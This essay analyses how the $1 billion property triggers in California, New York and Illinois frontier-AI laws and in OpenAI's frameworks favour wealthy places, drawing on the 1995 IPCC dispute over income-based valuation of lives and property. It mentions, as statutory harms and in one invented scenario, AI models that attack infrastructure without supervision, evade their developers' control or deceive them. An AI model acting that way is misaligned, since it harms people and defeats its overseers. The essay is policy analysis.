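# Geographic and income bias in dollar thresholds for AI harm

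## How AI thresholds count deaths and dollars

A dollar threshold for AI harm is a fixed sum above which a law or a company's safety policy treats the damage from an AI system as catastrophic. The law or policy usually sets a casualty threshold too, and passing either one is enough. Every victim counts equally toward the casualty threshold, but the dollar value of what a fire or an attack destroys depends on local prices and incomes, so the same physical harm reaches the dollar threshold sooner in a rich place than in a poor one.

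Suppose an AI model, acting without human supervision, attacks a city's gas network, and the resulting fires gut 10,000 homes and kill 20 people. In a rich city where each home costs $200,000 to rebuild, the loss is $2 billion. In a poor city, the homes shelter just as many people, but they are plainer and builders earn less, so each costs $20,000 to rebuild and the loss is $200 million. (These figures are invented.) Only the fire in the rich city would pass a $1 billion threshold; the poor city would have to lose more than 50,000 homes to pass it. If 60 people had died in each city, both fires would have passed a threshold of 50 casualties, whatever the homes were worth.

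### The wording

Three American states have put such a pair of figures into law. California was the first, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law on 29 September 2025. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law applies to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

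The act's central term is "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to either of two outcomes. The casualty trigger is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The dollar trigger is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the things on a short list:

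- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's governor signed the final version of that state's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's mainly in spelling out the word "fifty". Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The definition in that bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has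 the same two triggers and the same list. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls it "virtually identical" to the other two.

OpenAI has set its own threshold much higher. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which governs how the company handles its models' most dangerous capabilities, covers "severe harm". Under a footnote in the April 2025 version, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the footnote, OpenAI chose such a high threshold to give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size, and its safeguards also address many lesser harms. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, already included the hundreds of billions of dollars but gave no number of victims, only "many individuals".

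On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The company says its older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts California's figures but omits serious injuries, counting only more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in property damage or loss. The word "including" introduces these figures, so the definition may also cover other harms. The dollar figure in the older framework is at least 200 times as large.

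OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. Much of the framework dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to a new model, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists no replacement among its items from 7 October to 9 November.

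### What counts towards each trigger

Either trigger is enough on its own, so the dollar trigger can only add to the harms that count as catastrophic. Fifty-one deaths in a poor village meet the definition in all three states, however little the property there is worth, provided that the model did something on the list. Any bias in the dollar trigger therefore affects only incidents with 50 casualties or fewer. That is still a large class, since a cyberattack that wipes bank records or burns out transformers may ruin a great many people without killing or injuring more than 50.

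The pairing also implies a rough exchange rate of $1 billion to 50 people, or $20 million per casualty. The rate shows how much property damage the drafters were willing to set beside a given number of victims. It doesn't put a price on a life, because the dollar trigger counts only property. The rate was $10 million in the July 2025 draft, which, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, set the triggers at more than 100 people and $1 billion. By the time of a later Assembly analysis, the number of people had halved and the sum had not changed. OpenAI's framework works out at $100 million per casualty, using the smallest figures that fit its plurals (2,000 people and $200 billion).

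The July draft also differed in counting damage to "rights in money or property", where the enacted text counts only damage to property. A claim to unpaid wages would have fitted the older phrase without much argument. But SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", so the enacted text still covers data, patents and arguably bank balances. It seems to leave out lost working time and the earnings lost with it, such as those of a street trader whose customers cannot pay because the mobile network is down. People who own little and live on each day's earnings suffer much of their loss in that form. OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" is wider and could include such losses, though lost earnings are also smaller in dollars where wages are low.

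All three acts exclude losses in the value of equity (company shares). Without this exclusion, a fall of a few per cent in one large company's share price could meet the dollar trigger even if no property were damaged. Since investors in rich countries hold most of the world's shares by value, the exclusion probably somewhat reduces the tilt towards rich places.

None of the three definitions limits whose property counts or which country it must be in. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but it doesn't restrict where the harm occurs. On a plain reading, then, a burnt warehouse counts at its value whether it is in Lagos or Los Angeles. The definitions don't specify how to determine that value, although a building's repair cost and market price can differ widely. They also don't specify an exchange rate for losses in other currencies.

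They also do not adjust the sum for inflation. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must assess every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" need updating, but it does not have to review "catastrophic risk", the definition that contains the $1 billion threshold. The threshold will stay at $1 billion until the legislature changes it, and its real value will fall a little each year. In New York and Illinois, by contrast, agencies may recommend updates to any part of the act in their annual reports.

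### The duties that depend on the definition

All three acts require a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but none bans a model for posing such a risk. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but the deadlines differ among the acts.

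| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after facts support a reasonable belief |
| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
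| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York had originally planned maximum penalties ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The dollar trigger matters more for some of these duties than for others. A risk assessment covers possible future harm, so a developer that sells its model worldwide needs to find only one place where the damage could pass $1 billion. A model that can break into banks in Frankfurt can very likely break into banks in Dhaka, and the Frankfurt scenario brings that capability within the definition for everyone. The geographic and income bias would remain in such an assessment only for dangers specific to poorer places, such as an attack that works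 only on equipment that rich countries have already scrapped.

Local wealth can determine whether an incident must be reported, because incident reports concern harm that has already happened in a particular place. The acts list four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) and loss of control over a model both count if they cause even one death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside tests designed to elicit it. The fourth kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. This is the main way damage to property alone becomes reportable, and on the natural reading the damage must exceed $1 billion.

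In the two burning cities, the 20 deaths would make both fires reportable if the model had slipped out of its developer's control. If a criminal had used it to attack the gas network, arguably only the fire in the rich city would be reportable. The drafters of SB 53 did write a definition without a minimum sum in the part that protects whistleblowers, where theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to any property damage.

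### Pricing harm across unequal incomes

The dollar trigger measures property, but economists have argued about pricing harm to rich and poor mainly in connection with risks to life, and the vocabulary comes from there. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what a group would together pay for small cuts in the risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided. Take 100,000 people who each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from some hazard, so that on average one of them will die. If each would pay $10 to be free of the risk, the group would pay $1 million, and that is its VSL. Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk gives the same answer:

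VSL = $10 ÷ (1/100,000) = $1,000,000

A value of a statistical life (VSL) of $1 million doesn't mean that anyone in the group has agreed to die for that sum or put a price on a particular person. Suppose a second group faces the same risk with a tenth of the income, and each member would pay $1 to avoid it. Their VSL is $100,000, even though the same number of them can be expected to die and they may fear the risk just as much. Unequal figures like these appeared in the 1995 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, and set off a dispute over whether such an assessment should use them.

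The $10 in the example is a willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to avoid a harm, and income limits it. Willingness to accept is the least compensation a person would take to put up with the harm, and income does not cap it. A family living on $1,500 a year might raise $200 to keep its house from burning down but refuse $30,000 to let it burn. Market prices are closer to willingness to pay, because a price is what some buyer had the money to offer. Income therefore also limits the value of property under a trigger that uses market prices.

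The dollar value of a loss also depends on how the local currency is converted. The market exchange rate is the rate at which banks and traders swap currencies. Purchasing power parity (PPP) converts currencies by what they buy at home, which generally makes sums from poor countries look larger, because rents, haircuts and bricklaying are cheap there. Suppose a home in the poor city costs 2 million units of the local currency to rebuild. At a market rate of 100 units to the dollar, that is $20,000, as above. But if 40 units buy locally what a dollar buys in the United States, it is $50,000 at PPP, and the loss of 10,000 homes rises from $200 million to $500 million. The gap between the two cities shrinks from tenfold to fourfold, but the loss in the poor city is still only half the threshold.

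## The 1995 IPCC dispute and the case for equal values

In 1995, governments argued over a chapter of the IPCC's second assessment report in which economists put a price on the "social costs" of climate change, meaning the losses that warming would impose on people, land and property. The chapter's seven authors, led by David Pearce of University College London, valued lives in poor countries at as little as a fifteenth of lives in rich ones. Most of the protest was about the values placed on lives, but the authors had also put lower prices on wetlands, harvests and everything else in poor countries, and some critics wanted equal prices for those too. That second demand is directly relevant to a dollar trigger, because it counts property and the casualty trigger covers deaths.

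### The prices in the chapter

The authors worked from one scenario. They supposed that the carbon dioxide in the air had doubled since pre-industrial times and that the world had warmed by 2.5°C, and they estimated what a year in that climate would cost the economy of their own day. Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, traced all the regional estimates to two members of the team, Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol. (Aubrey Meyer and Tony Cooper belonged to a London pressure group that led the campaign against the chapter.)

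Fankhauser counted about a dozen kinds of damage, including the cost of sea walls, flooded land, lost wetlands, smaller harvests, extra air conditioning, scarcer water, storms and deaths from heat. The team's best guesses put worldwide damage at 1.5 to 2 per cent of a year's output.

The total counted each death at the value of a statistical life in the region where it would occur, based on willingness to pay. In *Global row over value of human life*, the journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported values from $1.5 million in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones. Lean (1995), in *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World*, reported from unpublished drafts that a life in the former Soviet Union was valued at £180,000, about a fifth of the Western figure. Campaigners often cited a ratio of ten to one instead of fifteen to one because an earlier paper by Fankhauser had valued a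 life in China at $150,000.

According to Meyer and Cooper, Fankhauser used a lower figure for the Third World in every category. He valued a lost hectare of wetland in China at a tenth of one in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich countries, partly because he thought people in rich countries got much more value from wetlands as places for recreation.

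The *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (March 1995), from Meyer and Cooper's Global Commons Institute, put the IPCC's yearly damage at $249 billion in the OECD and $132 billion in the rest of the world, or $192 billion and $107 billion without deaths. Deaths therefore made up $57 billion of the damage in the OECD and $25 billion elsewhere. At $1.5 million each, $57 billion represents 38,000 deaths. When the Institute repriced deaths outside the OECD at $1.5 million as well, their cost rose from $25 billion to $300 billion, which represents 200,000 deaths. The IPCC's figures therefore included about five times as many deaths in the rest of the world as in the OECD, but at less than half the total cost.

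With the other damage included, OECD countries bore about two-thirds of the world's losses. The Indian magazine Down To Earth found this one of the most surprising results, since those countries had only a fifth of the world's people and less than a fifth of its land.

### The letter, the veto and the refusal

The prices mattered for policy because the damage total fell just below some estimates of the cost of preventing the damage. Down To Earth put that cost at more than 2 per cent of world output. Meyer argued that accepting both figures would in effect have told governments that doing little was cheaper. David Pearce denied that his work was a blueprint for inaction and pointed out that he had often called for action on global warming.

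The Global Commons Institute had been collecting signatures against the unequal values since June 1994, and at least one IPCC lead author, Youba Sokona of Mali, had signed. On 24 March 1995, days before the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention opened in Berlin, India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to his counterparts in more than two dozen countries. In the letter, which the Global Commons Institute reprinted, he called the economists' procedures "absurd and discriminatory" and refused to accept that the value of a life should be proportional to the victim's income. He wrote that developing countries had no responsibility for causing climate change. He also objected to stating the damage in US dollars, because converting at exchange rates made losses in developing countries look smaller than they were. This objection applied to crops and buildings as well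 as lives.

The chapter's summary for policymakers was due for approval in Geneva in late July. Just before the meeting, Lean reported that the economists had conceded in the drafts that their calculations "reflect discrimination against the less well off". Sir Crispin Tickell, the British prime minister's chief adviser on the environment, called the calculations "ludicrous". Michael Grubb of the Royal Institute of International Affairs thought the range of 1.5 to 2 per cent was "ridiculously definite", and said the true cost could be anywhere between virtually nothing and 25 per cent of world output.

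In Geneva, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said that the work contained errors. Cuba rejected the text outright and Brazil lodged a formal protest. The objecting delegates wanted one value for every life, preferably the higher one. But IPCC rules required the summary to reflect the authors' chapter, and the authors would not change it. "We won't be revising it," David Pearce told Fred Pearce in August, "and we have no intention of apologising for our work." He accepted that a common value might be legitimate, but said that the IPCC had not asked his team for one. He suggested leaving the chapter out of the report. The panel called another meeting, in Montreal in October.

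### The approved summary

Governments eventually approved a heavily qualified version of the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*. In its section on damage, they described the literature as controversial, noted that researchers had often extrapolated from rich countries to poor ones, and recorded "no consensus about how to value statistical lives". The range of 1.5 to 2 per cent became "a few per cent of world GDP".

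The governments admitted that an equal impact in two countries, such as the same increase in deaths, "would receive very different weights" in a global total that took income differences as given. They also admitted that, in virtually all the literature, economists had priced lives in developing countries below lives in rich ones and had not "equally valued" other damage there either. The only reason given in the summary is that national circumstances differ. The press had paid little attention to the other damage, but it is the part of the dispute closest to a dollar trigger.

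The summary also distinguishes between two ways of valuing lives equally. The first gives every death the global average value, which could leave the world total unchanged but markedly raise developing countries' share of it. The second gives every death the rich-country value, which would multiply the total "several times" and raise developing countries' share further.

Pricing every death at the average is enough to treat the dead equally, while choosing a higher price adds a separate judgement about how large the whole loss is. In the Global Commons Institute's figures, the 238,000 deaths cost $82 billion in total, or an average of about $345,000 each. If every death is priced at that average, the total stays the same, but the share outside the OECD rises from 30 per cent to 84 per cent, which is its share of the deaths. At $1.5 million per death, the share is still 84 per cent, but the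 total is $357 billion. The non-OECD share of all damage does rise at the higher price, because deaths then make up more of the damage.

Times Higher Education reported that, according to the summary, valuing all lives equally would have reversed the authors' conclusion about whether preventing warming was worthwhile. The approved text contains no such claim. Damage several times higher might well exceed the cost of cutting emissions, but the governments left that comparison to the reader.

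### The case for equal values

Meyer and Cooper's recalculation appeared in September 1995, between the Geneva and Montreal meetings. It contains the most developed case for equal values from the chapter's critics and begins with the choice between willingness to pay and willingness to accept.

Meyer and Cooper argued that willingness to pay suits benefits, which people might buy, but is the wrong measure for harm that other people impose. They wanted to measure losses by willingness to accept. They cited a 1993 panel on valuation methods, whose members included the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, for the view that this is the "conceptually correct" measure. They thought willingness to pay looked plausible because the chapter had called avoided damage a benefit.

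The disagreement is about whether people have a right not to be harmed or must pay to prevent the harm. Suppose a dam will flood a village's fields. If the villagers have a right to the fields, the builder must offer enough to make them agree. If they have no such right, they must raise the money to keep the water out, and a poor village can raise very little. People in low-emitting countries never agreed to a warmer climate, so it is hard to see why economists should measure their loss by what they could afford to pay to avoid it. The same is true of people whose bank records or power supply an AI system destroys, since they usually would not have been asked either.

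This argument supports higher values in poor countries, but it doesn't by itself support equal ones. Fankhauser and Tol objected, in a reply printed with the paper, that a rich person would also demand more compensation than a poor one. Meyer and Cooper also didn't measure what people would accept for a risk of death. They conceded that only experts, usually from OECD countries, could assign such values to climate damage, and they used Fankhauser's $1.5 million for every life, although that figure came from willingness to pay in rich countries. If they had applied their preferred measure throughout, the damage estimate for the OECD would have risen too.

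Meyer and Cooper based equal values on the moral premise that nobody's life should be worth less because of nationality, race or gender. They thought this applied to statistical lives as much as to named people. Economists answered that their figures priced small changes in risk, not lives, but Meyer and Cooper did not see why that should make inequality acceptable. If a theory led to unequal values, they wrote, that only showed that the theory didn't apply. They also argued that a Chinese life and an American life lost in 2050 must have the same present value, so analysts could not bring the inequality back by discounting the future faster in some regions than in others.

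They used a separate argument, based on responsibility, to justify choosing the rich-country value over an average. They argued that past and present consumption in rich countries had caused most of the damage, so those countries should pay at the rates they would apply to themselves. The Global Commons Institute attributed 83 per cent of the industrial carbon dioxide accumulated since 1860 to industrial countries. Local rates also make the same injury cheaper to inflict on poor people, which gives a polluter with a choice of sites a reason to pick the poorest.

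The argument from responsibility fits AI harm quite well, since the developers that the American acts cover are large companies based mostly in rich countries. It fits a threshold less well, because a threshold only determines which harms a developer must assess and report, and doesn't compensate anyone. Still, a developer that must report a wrecked port in California but not an identical one in Senegal is required to give the Senegalese port less attention, which is a milder form of the inequality that Meyer and Cooper complained of.

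### Equal prices for land and other property

Meyer and Cooper then extended equal valuation from lives to all other damage, under the name "parity-unit-damage-valuation". Under this approach, a hectare of wetland, for example, would have the same price in every country. They admitted that the case for this lacked "the absolutely imperative character" of the case for valuing lives equally.

Their main example was the Chinese wetland. A lost wetland may not return for centuries, and they saw no reason to assume that future Chinese people would need wetlands less than Americans would, for recreation or for a living. This argument is persuasive for land that people use directly. A marsh that feeds a village does at least as much for the people there as a marsh of the same size does for birdwatchers elsewhere, and probably more. The argument is less persuasive for things that people can replace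 at local prices, such as the sea walls that Fankhauser and Tol mentioned in their reply.

Meyer and Cooper also questioned the consistency of Fankhauser's regional approach, because incomes varied enormously within each region. The OECD included Turkey, southern Italy and Native American communities, while hundreds of millions of people outside it lived at or above the median OECD standard. They wrote that the differences within regions were of the same order of magnitude as those between them. An economist who uses one price for a whole region therefore ignores income gaps comparable to those between rich and poor regions. This makes the regional boundary look like an arbitrary place to start taking income into account, though it doesn't prove that one world price is right.

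They also had an argument that required no moral premise. Fankhauser's method in effect kept each region's share of world output in 2050 where it had been in 1988. Many forecasters expected poor countries to catch up at least partly, and their willingness to pay would rise with their incomes. Meyer made the same point to Fred Pearce, adding that the IPCC's own work on emissions assumed that poor nations would grow richer. If so, the panel included future growth in its emissions forecasts but left it out when it valued victims' lives. This argument doesn't work against a dollar trigger, which applies to incidents when they happen and at the prices of that time.

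Equal prices for property also require choosing a unit to count, which isn't necessary for lives and is harder for buildings than for wetlands. In the earlier example of two burning cities, homes cost $200,000 to rebuild in the rich city and $20,000 in the poor one. If every home is priced at $200,000, a fire in either city reaches $1 billion at 5,000 homes, and both fires meet the threshold. The dollar threshold is then in effect a count of homes. But the rich city's homes were also more elaborate, so pricing them by the square metre or by the quality of the fittings would give a different answer.

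### Lives and property in the recalculation

Meyer and Cooper applied their prices to Fankhauser's damage estimates one step at a time, which shows how much each step added. They began with his totals for 2.5°C of warming, $181 billion in the OECD and $89 billion in developing countries, by which they meant all countries outside the OECD. They raised the warming expected by 2050 to 3°C to account for climate feedbacks and a reduction in sulphur pollution, which cools the planet. This increased the totals to $325 billion and $160 billion. They then applied OECD values to lives in developing countries, and after that to all other damage there. The table gives their medium case for a single year in 1988 dollars, with shares calculated from their totals.

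| Prices used for developing countries | Developing countries | OECD | World | Developing countries' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fankhauser's own | $160 billion | $325 billion | $485 billion | 33% |
| Lives at the OECD value | $514 billion | $325 billion | $838 billion | 61% |
| Lives and all other damage at OECD values | $1,217 billion | $325 billion | $1,542 billion | 79% |

The physical effects, such as deaths and flooded land, are the same across the rows, but the developing countries' share of the world's damage rises from a third to nearly four-fifths.

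Valuing lives equally across countries added $354 billion to the damage estimate, and valuing all other losses equally added $703 billion, about twice as much. The public argument was nearly all about lives, but most of the undervaluation in dollars was in land, harvests, water and other goods. The dollar trigger covers only some of these losses, because lost production is not property damage under the American acts. For the losses it does cover, there is no count of victims, each weighted equally, to offset the low prices.

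The reason is that deaths were a small part of the original damage total. Meyer and Cooper found that, at 2.5°C of warming, valuing lives equally raised the developing countries' total from $89 billion to $258 billion. If Fankhauser priced the average life outside the OECD at a tenth of the OECD value, deaths must originally have accounted for about $19 billion and other damage for about $70 billion. With OECD prices for everything, the total was $697 billion, of which deaths made up about $190 billion. Other damage had therefore risen to about $510 billion, roughly seven times its original value, compared with ten times for deaths.

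A sevenfold price gap means that a poor region would have to suffer about seven times as much physical damage as a rich one to record the same loss in dollars. The sevenfold figure is a rough average over many kinds of damage, based on assumed rather than observed prices. Fankhauser had also already adjusted the underlying figures for purchasing power, which narrows the gap.

The shares follow a slightly different pattern from the totals. Valuing lives equally raised the developing countries' share by 28 percentage points, and then using equal prices for the other damage raised it by only 18. But these figures depend on the order of the steps. If the two increases simply add up, repricing the other damage first would raise the share from 33 to about 73 per cent, and repricing the lives would then add only a few points.

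Other damage also added more than lives at 2.5°C ($439 billion against $169 billion) and at the low end of Meyer and Cooper's range ($163 billion against $31 billion). At the high end, with about 5.3°C of warming, lives added more ($2,856 billion against $2,374 billion). This is probably because they modelled damage as an S-shaped curve that rises with temperature towards a ceiling, which they calculated from a region's output and the value of its people's lives. The ceiling rose to about $100 trillion a year when they repriced the lives, and stayed there when they repriced the property. The model therefore left less room for property to add damage at high temperatures, which makes the medium and low cases the better guide.

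### The purchasing-power error

Critics also found a clear arithmetic mistake in the chapter. The chapter put damage at 1 to 1.5 per cent of income in the OECD and 2 to 9 per cent in other regions. On those figures, poor countries' losses looked large relative to their incomes, even if they were small in dollars.

But the authors had calculated the damage in poor countries at purchasing power parity (PPP) and then divided it by incomes converted at market exchange rates. The first conversion makes sums from poor countries larger and the second doesn't, so the percentages came out too high. Meyer and Cooper gave China as an example. Fankhauser put its damage at $16.7 billion in local purchasing power. China's output in 1988 was $356 billion at market rates and $2,431 billion at PPP:

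- damage at PPP ÷ output at market rates = $16.7 billion ÷ $356 billion = 4.7%
- damage at PPP ÷ output at PPP = $16.7 billion ÷ $2,431 billion = 0.7%

Only the lower figure is an actual share. The economist Paul Ekins remarked that anyone may divide any number by any other, but the result of the chapter's division was not a percentage loss.

For developing countries as a whole, the correction cut the losses roughly in half. In Meyer and Cooper's table, Fankhauser's damage comes to 0.9 per cent of income in developing countries and 1.6 per cent in the OECD. So once corrected, his own prices implied that warming hurt rich countries more, even as a share of income. Before the correction, the inflated percentages had made the chapter's low prices look less harsh. Meyer and Cooper took the result as evidence that the prices were wrong, not that poor countries had little to fear.

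Tol called the mistake a "slip in the literature" that had "amazingly survived many reviews", but said the IPCC could not correct the literature. Meyer and Cooper replied that the slip was in work by Tol, Fankhauser and David Pearce, who were all lead authors on the chapter and free to correct it. In their printed reply, Fankhauser and Tol denied that there was one right way to express the figures, but promised figures corrected for purchasing power parity. The approved summary still gives considerably higher losses for developing countries as a share of output, and it has no note about exchange rates.

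The critics seem to have made a mistake too. In its March submission, the Global Commons Institute assumed that the chapter's damage figures were at market exchange rates and converted them to PPP, which cut the OECD's share of the damage other than deaths from 64 to 44 per cent. By September, the chapter's authors had told Meyer and Cooper that the damage figures, at least for developing countries, were already at PPP. If that is right, the institute adjusted those figures a second time, and Nath's complaint that the economists had avoided PPP was at best half right, because they had used it for damage but not for incomes.

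Both mistakes are easy to repeat when adding dollar amounts from rich and poor countries. For instance, a threshold set as a share of national output would need the loss and the output measured in the same kind of dollar.

### The weaker assumptions

Meyer and Cooper's headline estimate was much larger than anything in the table above. They put the likely damage in 2050 at 12 to 130 per cent of world output, with a medium figure of 53 per cent. Almost all the difference comes from their last step, which added harms that Fankhauser had left out and raised the estimated damage in developing countries from $1,217 billion to $10,830 billion.

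Most of this increase comes from malnutrition. A 1992 report to the European Commission by Olav Hohmeyer and Michael Gärtner had forecast at least 10 million extra deaths a year from hunger. Meyer and Cooper halved that number by judgement and priced each death at $1.5 million, for a total of $7.5 trillion. That was about 97 per cent of the $7.7 trillion that the whole step added in developing countries at 2.5°C. Fankhauser and Tol called the forecasts in the 1992 report "huge overestimates" compared with more sophisticated work on malnutrition and malaria. The report had also put the accumulated damage by 2030 at up to $900 trillion, far above other estimates. Fankhauser's own figure for hunger deaths was zero, which was almost certainly wrong too, but the disagreement over deaths is about food supplies in a warmer world and has little bearing on which prices are fair.

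The price of a malaria case rested on even less evidence. Meyer and Cooper asked a small sample of British people what lump sum they would accept for the increased risk of catching the disease. The answers ranged from £5,000 to £1 million, and Meyer and Cooper applied the most common one, £50,000, to cases worldwide. It is at least a willingness-to-accept figure, the only one they collected themselves, but the two-hundredfold range of answers shows how hard such figures are to estimate.

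They also called their curve for damage at different temperatures "crude". They set it by assuming that 30°C of warming would cause 90 per cent of the greatest possible damage, though nobody had any evidence about the damage from that much warming. On this curve, an extra half a degree of warming raised Fankhauser's damage estimate by 80 per cent.

The comparison between lives and property uses only the damage that Fankhauser himself counted, without the added harms, and at 2.5°C it doesn't depend on the extra warming either. It does depend on valuing all of that damage at OECD prices, including work that local builders would do at local wages. Pricing that work at OECD rates probably makes $703 billion too high a measure of what poor countries would lose, and Meyer and Cooper did not separate it from the wetlands and farmland for which their case was strongest.

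## The case for leaving money values unadjusted

The economists whom Meyer and Cooper criticised argued that a value of a statistical life (VSL) measures how much of their own income people would give up for a little more safety, and that an analyst who substitutes a richer country's figure overrules those people's choices. They did not claim that poor people mattered less than rich people. David Pearce told Times Higher Education that his chapter "simply says that people value risks differently", and that income affects how they value them.

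Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) make the same argument more generally in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Money matters in benefit-cost analysis, they argue, only because it represents the other things people could have. A household that spends more on avoiding a small risk has less for food or schooling, and analysts usually assume that people are the best judges of their own welfare.

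### Safety, food and cash

Suppose crash barriers would cut each resident's risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 and would cost $50 per resident. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, put the value of a statistical life at $9.6 million in the United States and $45,000 in Burundi, where yearly income per person was $260. On those figures, an average American would pay up to $960 for the barriers and an average Burundian up to $4.50. If Burundi's government used the American value, it would build the barriers and tax each resident $50, almost a fifth of a year's income, for something worth $4.50 to them, which would leave them worse off by their own judgement.

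If a foreign donor pays for the barriers, the residents gain, but they would gain more from $50 in cash, since they would spend very little of it on barriers. Defenders of unadjusted values therefore treat efficiency and distribution as separate questions. On their view, a project is efficient if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. They also think that if poor people have too little, a government or donor should give them money and let them choose what to buy.

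The same dispute arises within rich countries. American federal agencies use one VSL for everybody, and *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2023) sets out the arguments on both sides. Supporters say a uniform value respects people's equality, takes harm to the poor as seriously as harm to the rich, and builds some redistribution into regulation. Opponents say poor people should not have to pay more for safety than they are willing to pay.

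Whether a high VSL helps poor households depends largely on who pays for the added safety. If a drinking water rule raises everyone's water bill, a high VSL can make poor households buy safety at a price they would refuse. If a factory's shareholders pay, poor neighbours get the added safety for free, so a high VSL helps them.

In an earlier law review article, Sunstein argued for letting the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary with income. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Backdoor Discrimination of Cost Benefit Analysis* gives the example of a rule against toxins in caviar. Such a rule would use a higher VSL because the people it protects are mostly rich. The group accepts that Sunstein was not calling poor people "worth less", but objects that rules protecting the rich would be stricter than rules protecting the poor.

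### David Pearce's replies to the critics

David Pearce also thought that equal values would be unaffordable. He told Times Higher Education that spending on foreign aid and on averting disasters would rise until "we would end up allocating all our national income to life-saving." His concern has some basis, since roughly 50 million people a year were dying in the mid-1990s, and at $1.5 million each their deaths would come to $75 trillion, more than twice the world's output. But a VSL is only a ceiling on what a safety measure should cost for each death it avoids. Many measures cost far less than that, many deaths cannot be prevented at any price, and recording a loss at $1.5 million doesn't oblige anyone to spend that much.

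He told the journalist Fred Pearce that there was no scientific basis for valuing every life at the rich-country level, and described the quarrel as "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He said that averaging the values would not change the study's conclusions much. That is true if the average is taken over the people who die, because the total stays the same, but it may be false for other averages. Most deaths from climate change will probably occur in poor countries, so an average over the world's population is higher than an average over the victims.

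The IPCC (2007) later cited estimates that valuing every death at a global average could raise the cost of deaths as much as fivefold. The estimates came from a 1997 paper by Fankhauser, Tol and David Pearce himself. In the Global Commons Institute's version of the 1995 figures, deaths made up $82 billion of the $381 billion in yearly damage. Multiplying the cost of deaths by five would raise the total to $709 billion, and its share of world output from 1.5–2 per cent to about 2.8–3.7 per cent. An increase of that size could have changed how the damage compared with the cost of preventing it.

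Fankhauser and Tol used unequal values again in a later article in the journal *Mitigation and Adaptation Strategies for Global Change*. A response, *The value of human life in global warming impacts*, called the procedure "morally unacceptable to most of the world" and said it needlessly damaged support for action on warming. It recommended giving human life a money value of zero, which would remove deaths from the dollar total. The American AI acts similarly leave deaths out of the dollar trigger.

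### How the VSL varies with income

Since most countries have no reliable VSL of their own, economists usually start from a rich country's value and adjust it for income. The adjustment depends on the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by one per cent:

VSL in the poor country = VSL in the rich country × (income in the poor country ÷ income in the rich country)^elasticity

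With an elasticity of 1, the VSL is the same number of years' income everywhere. If the elasticity is below 1, the VSL falls more slowly than income, and if it is above 1, the VSL falls faster.

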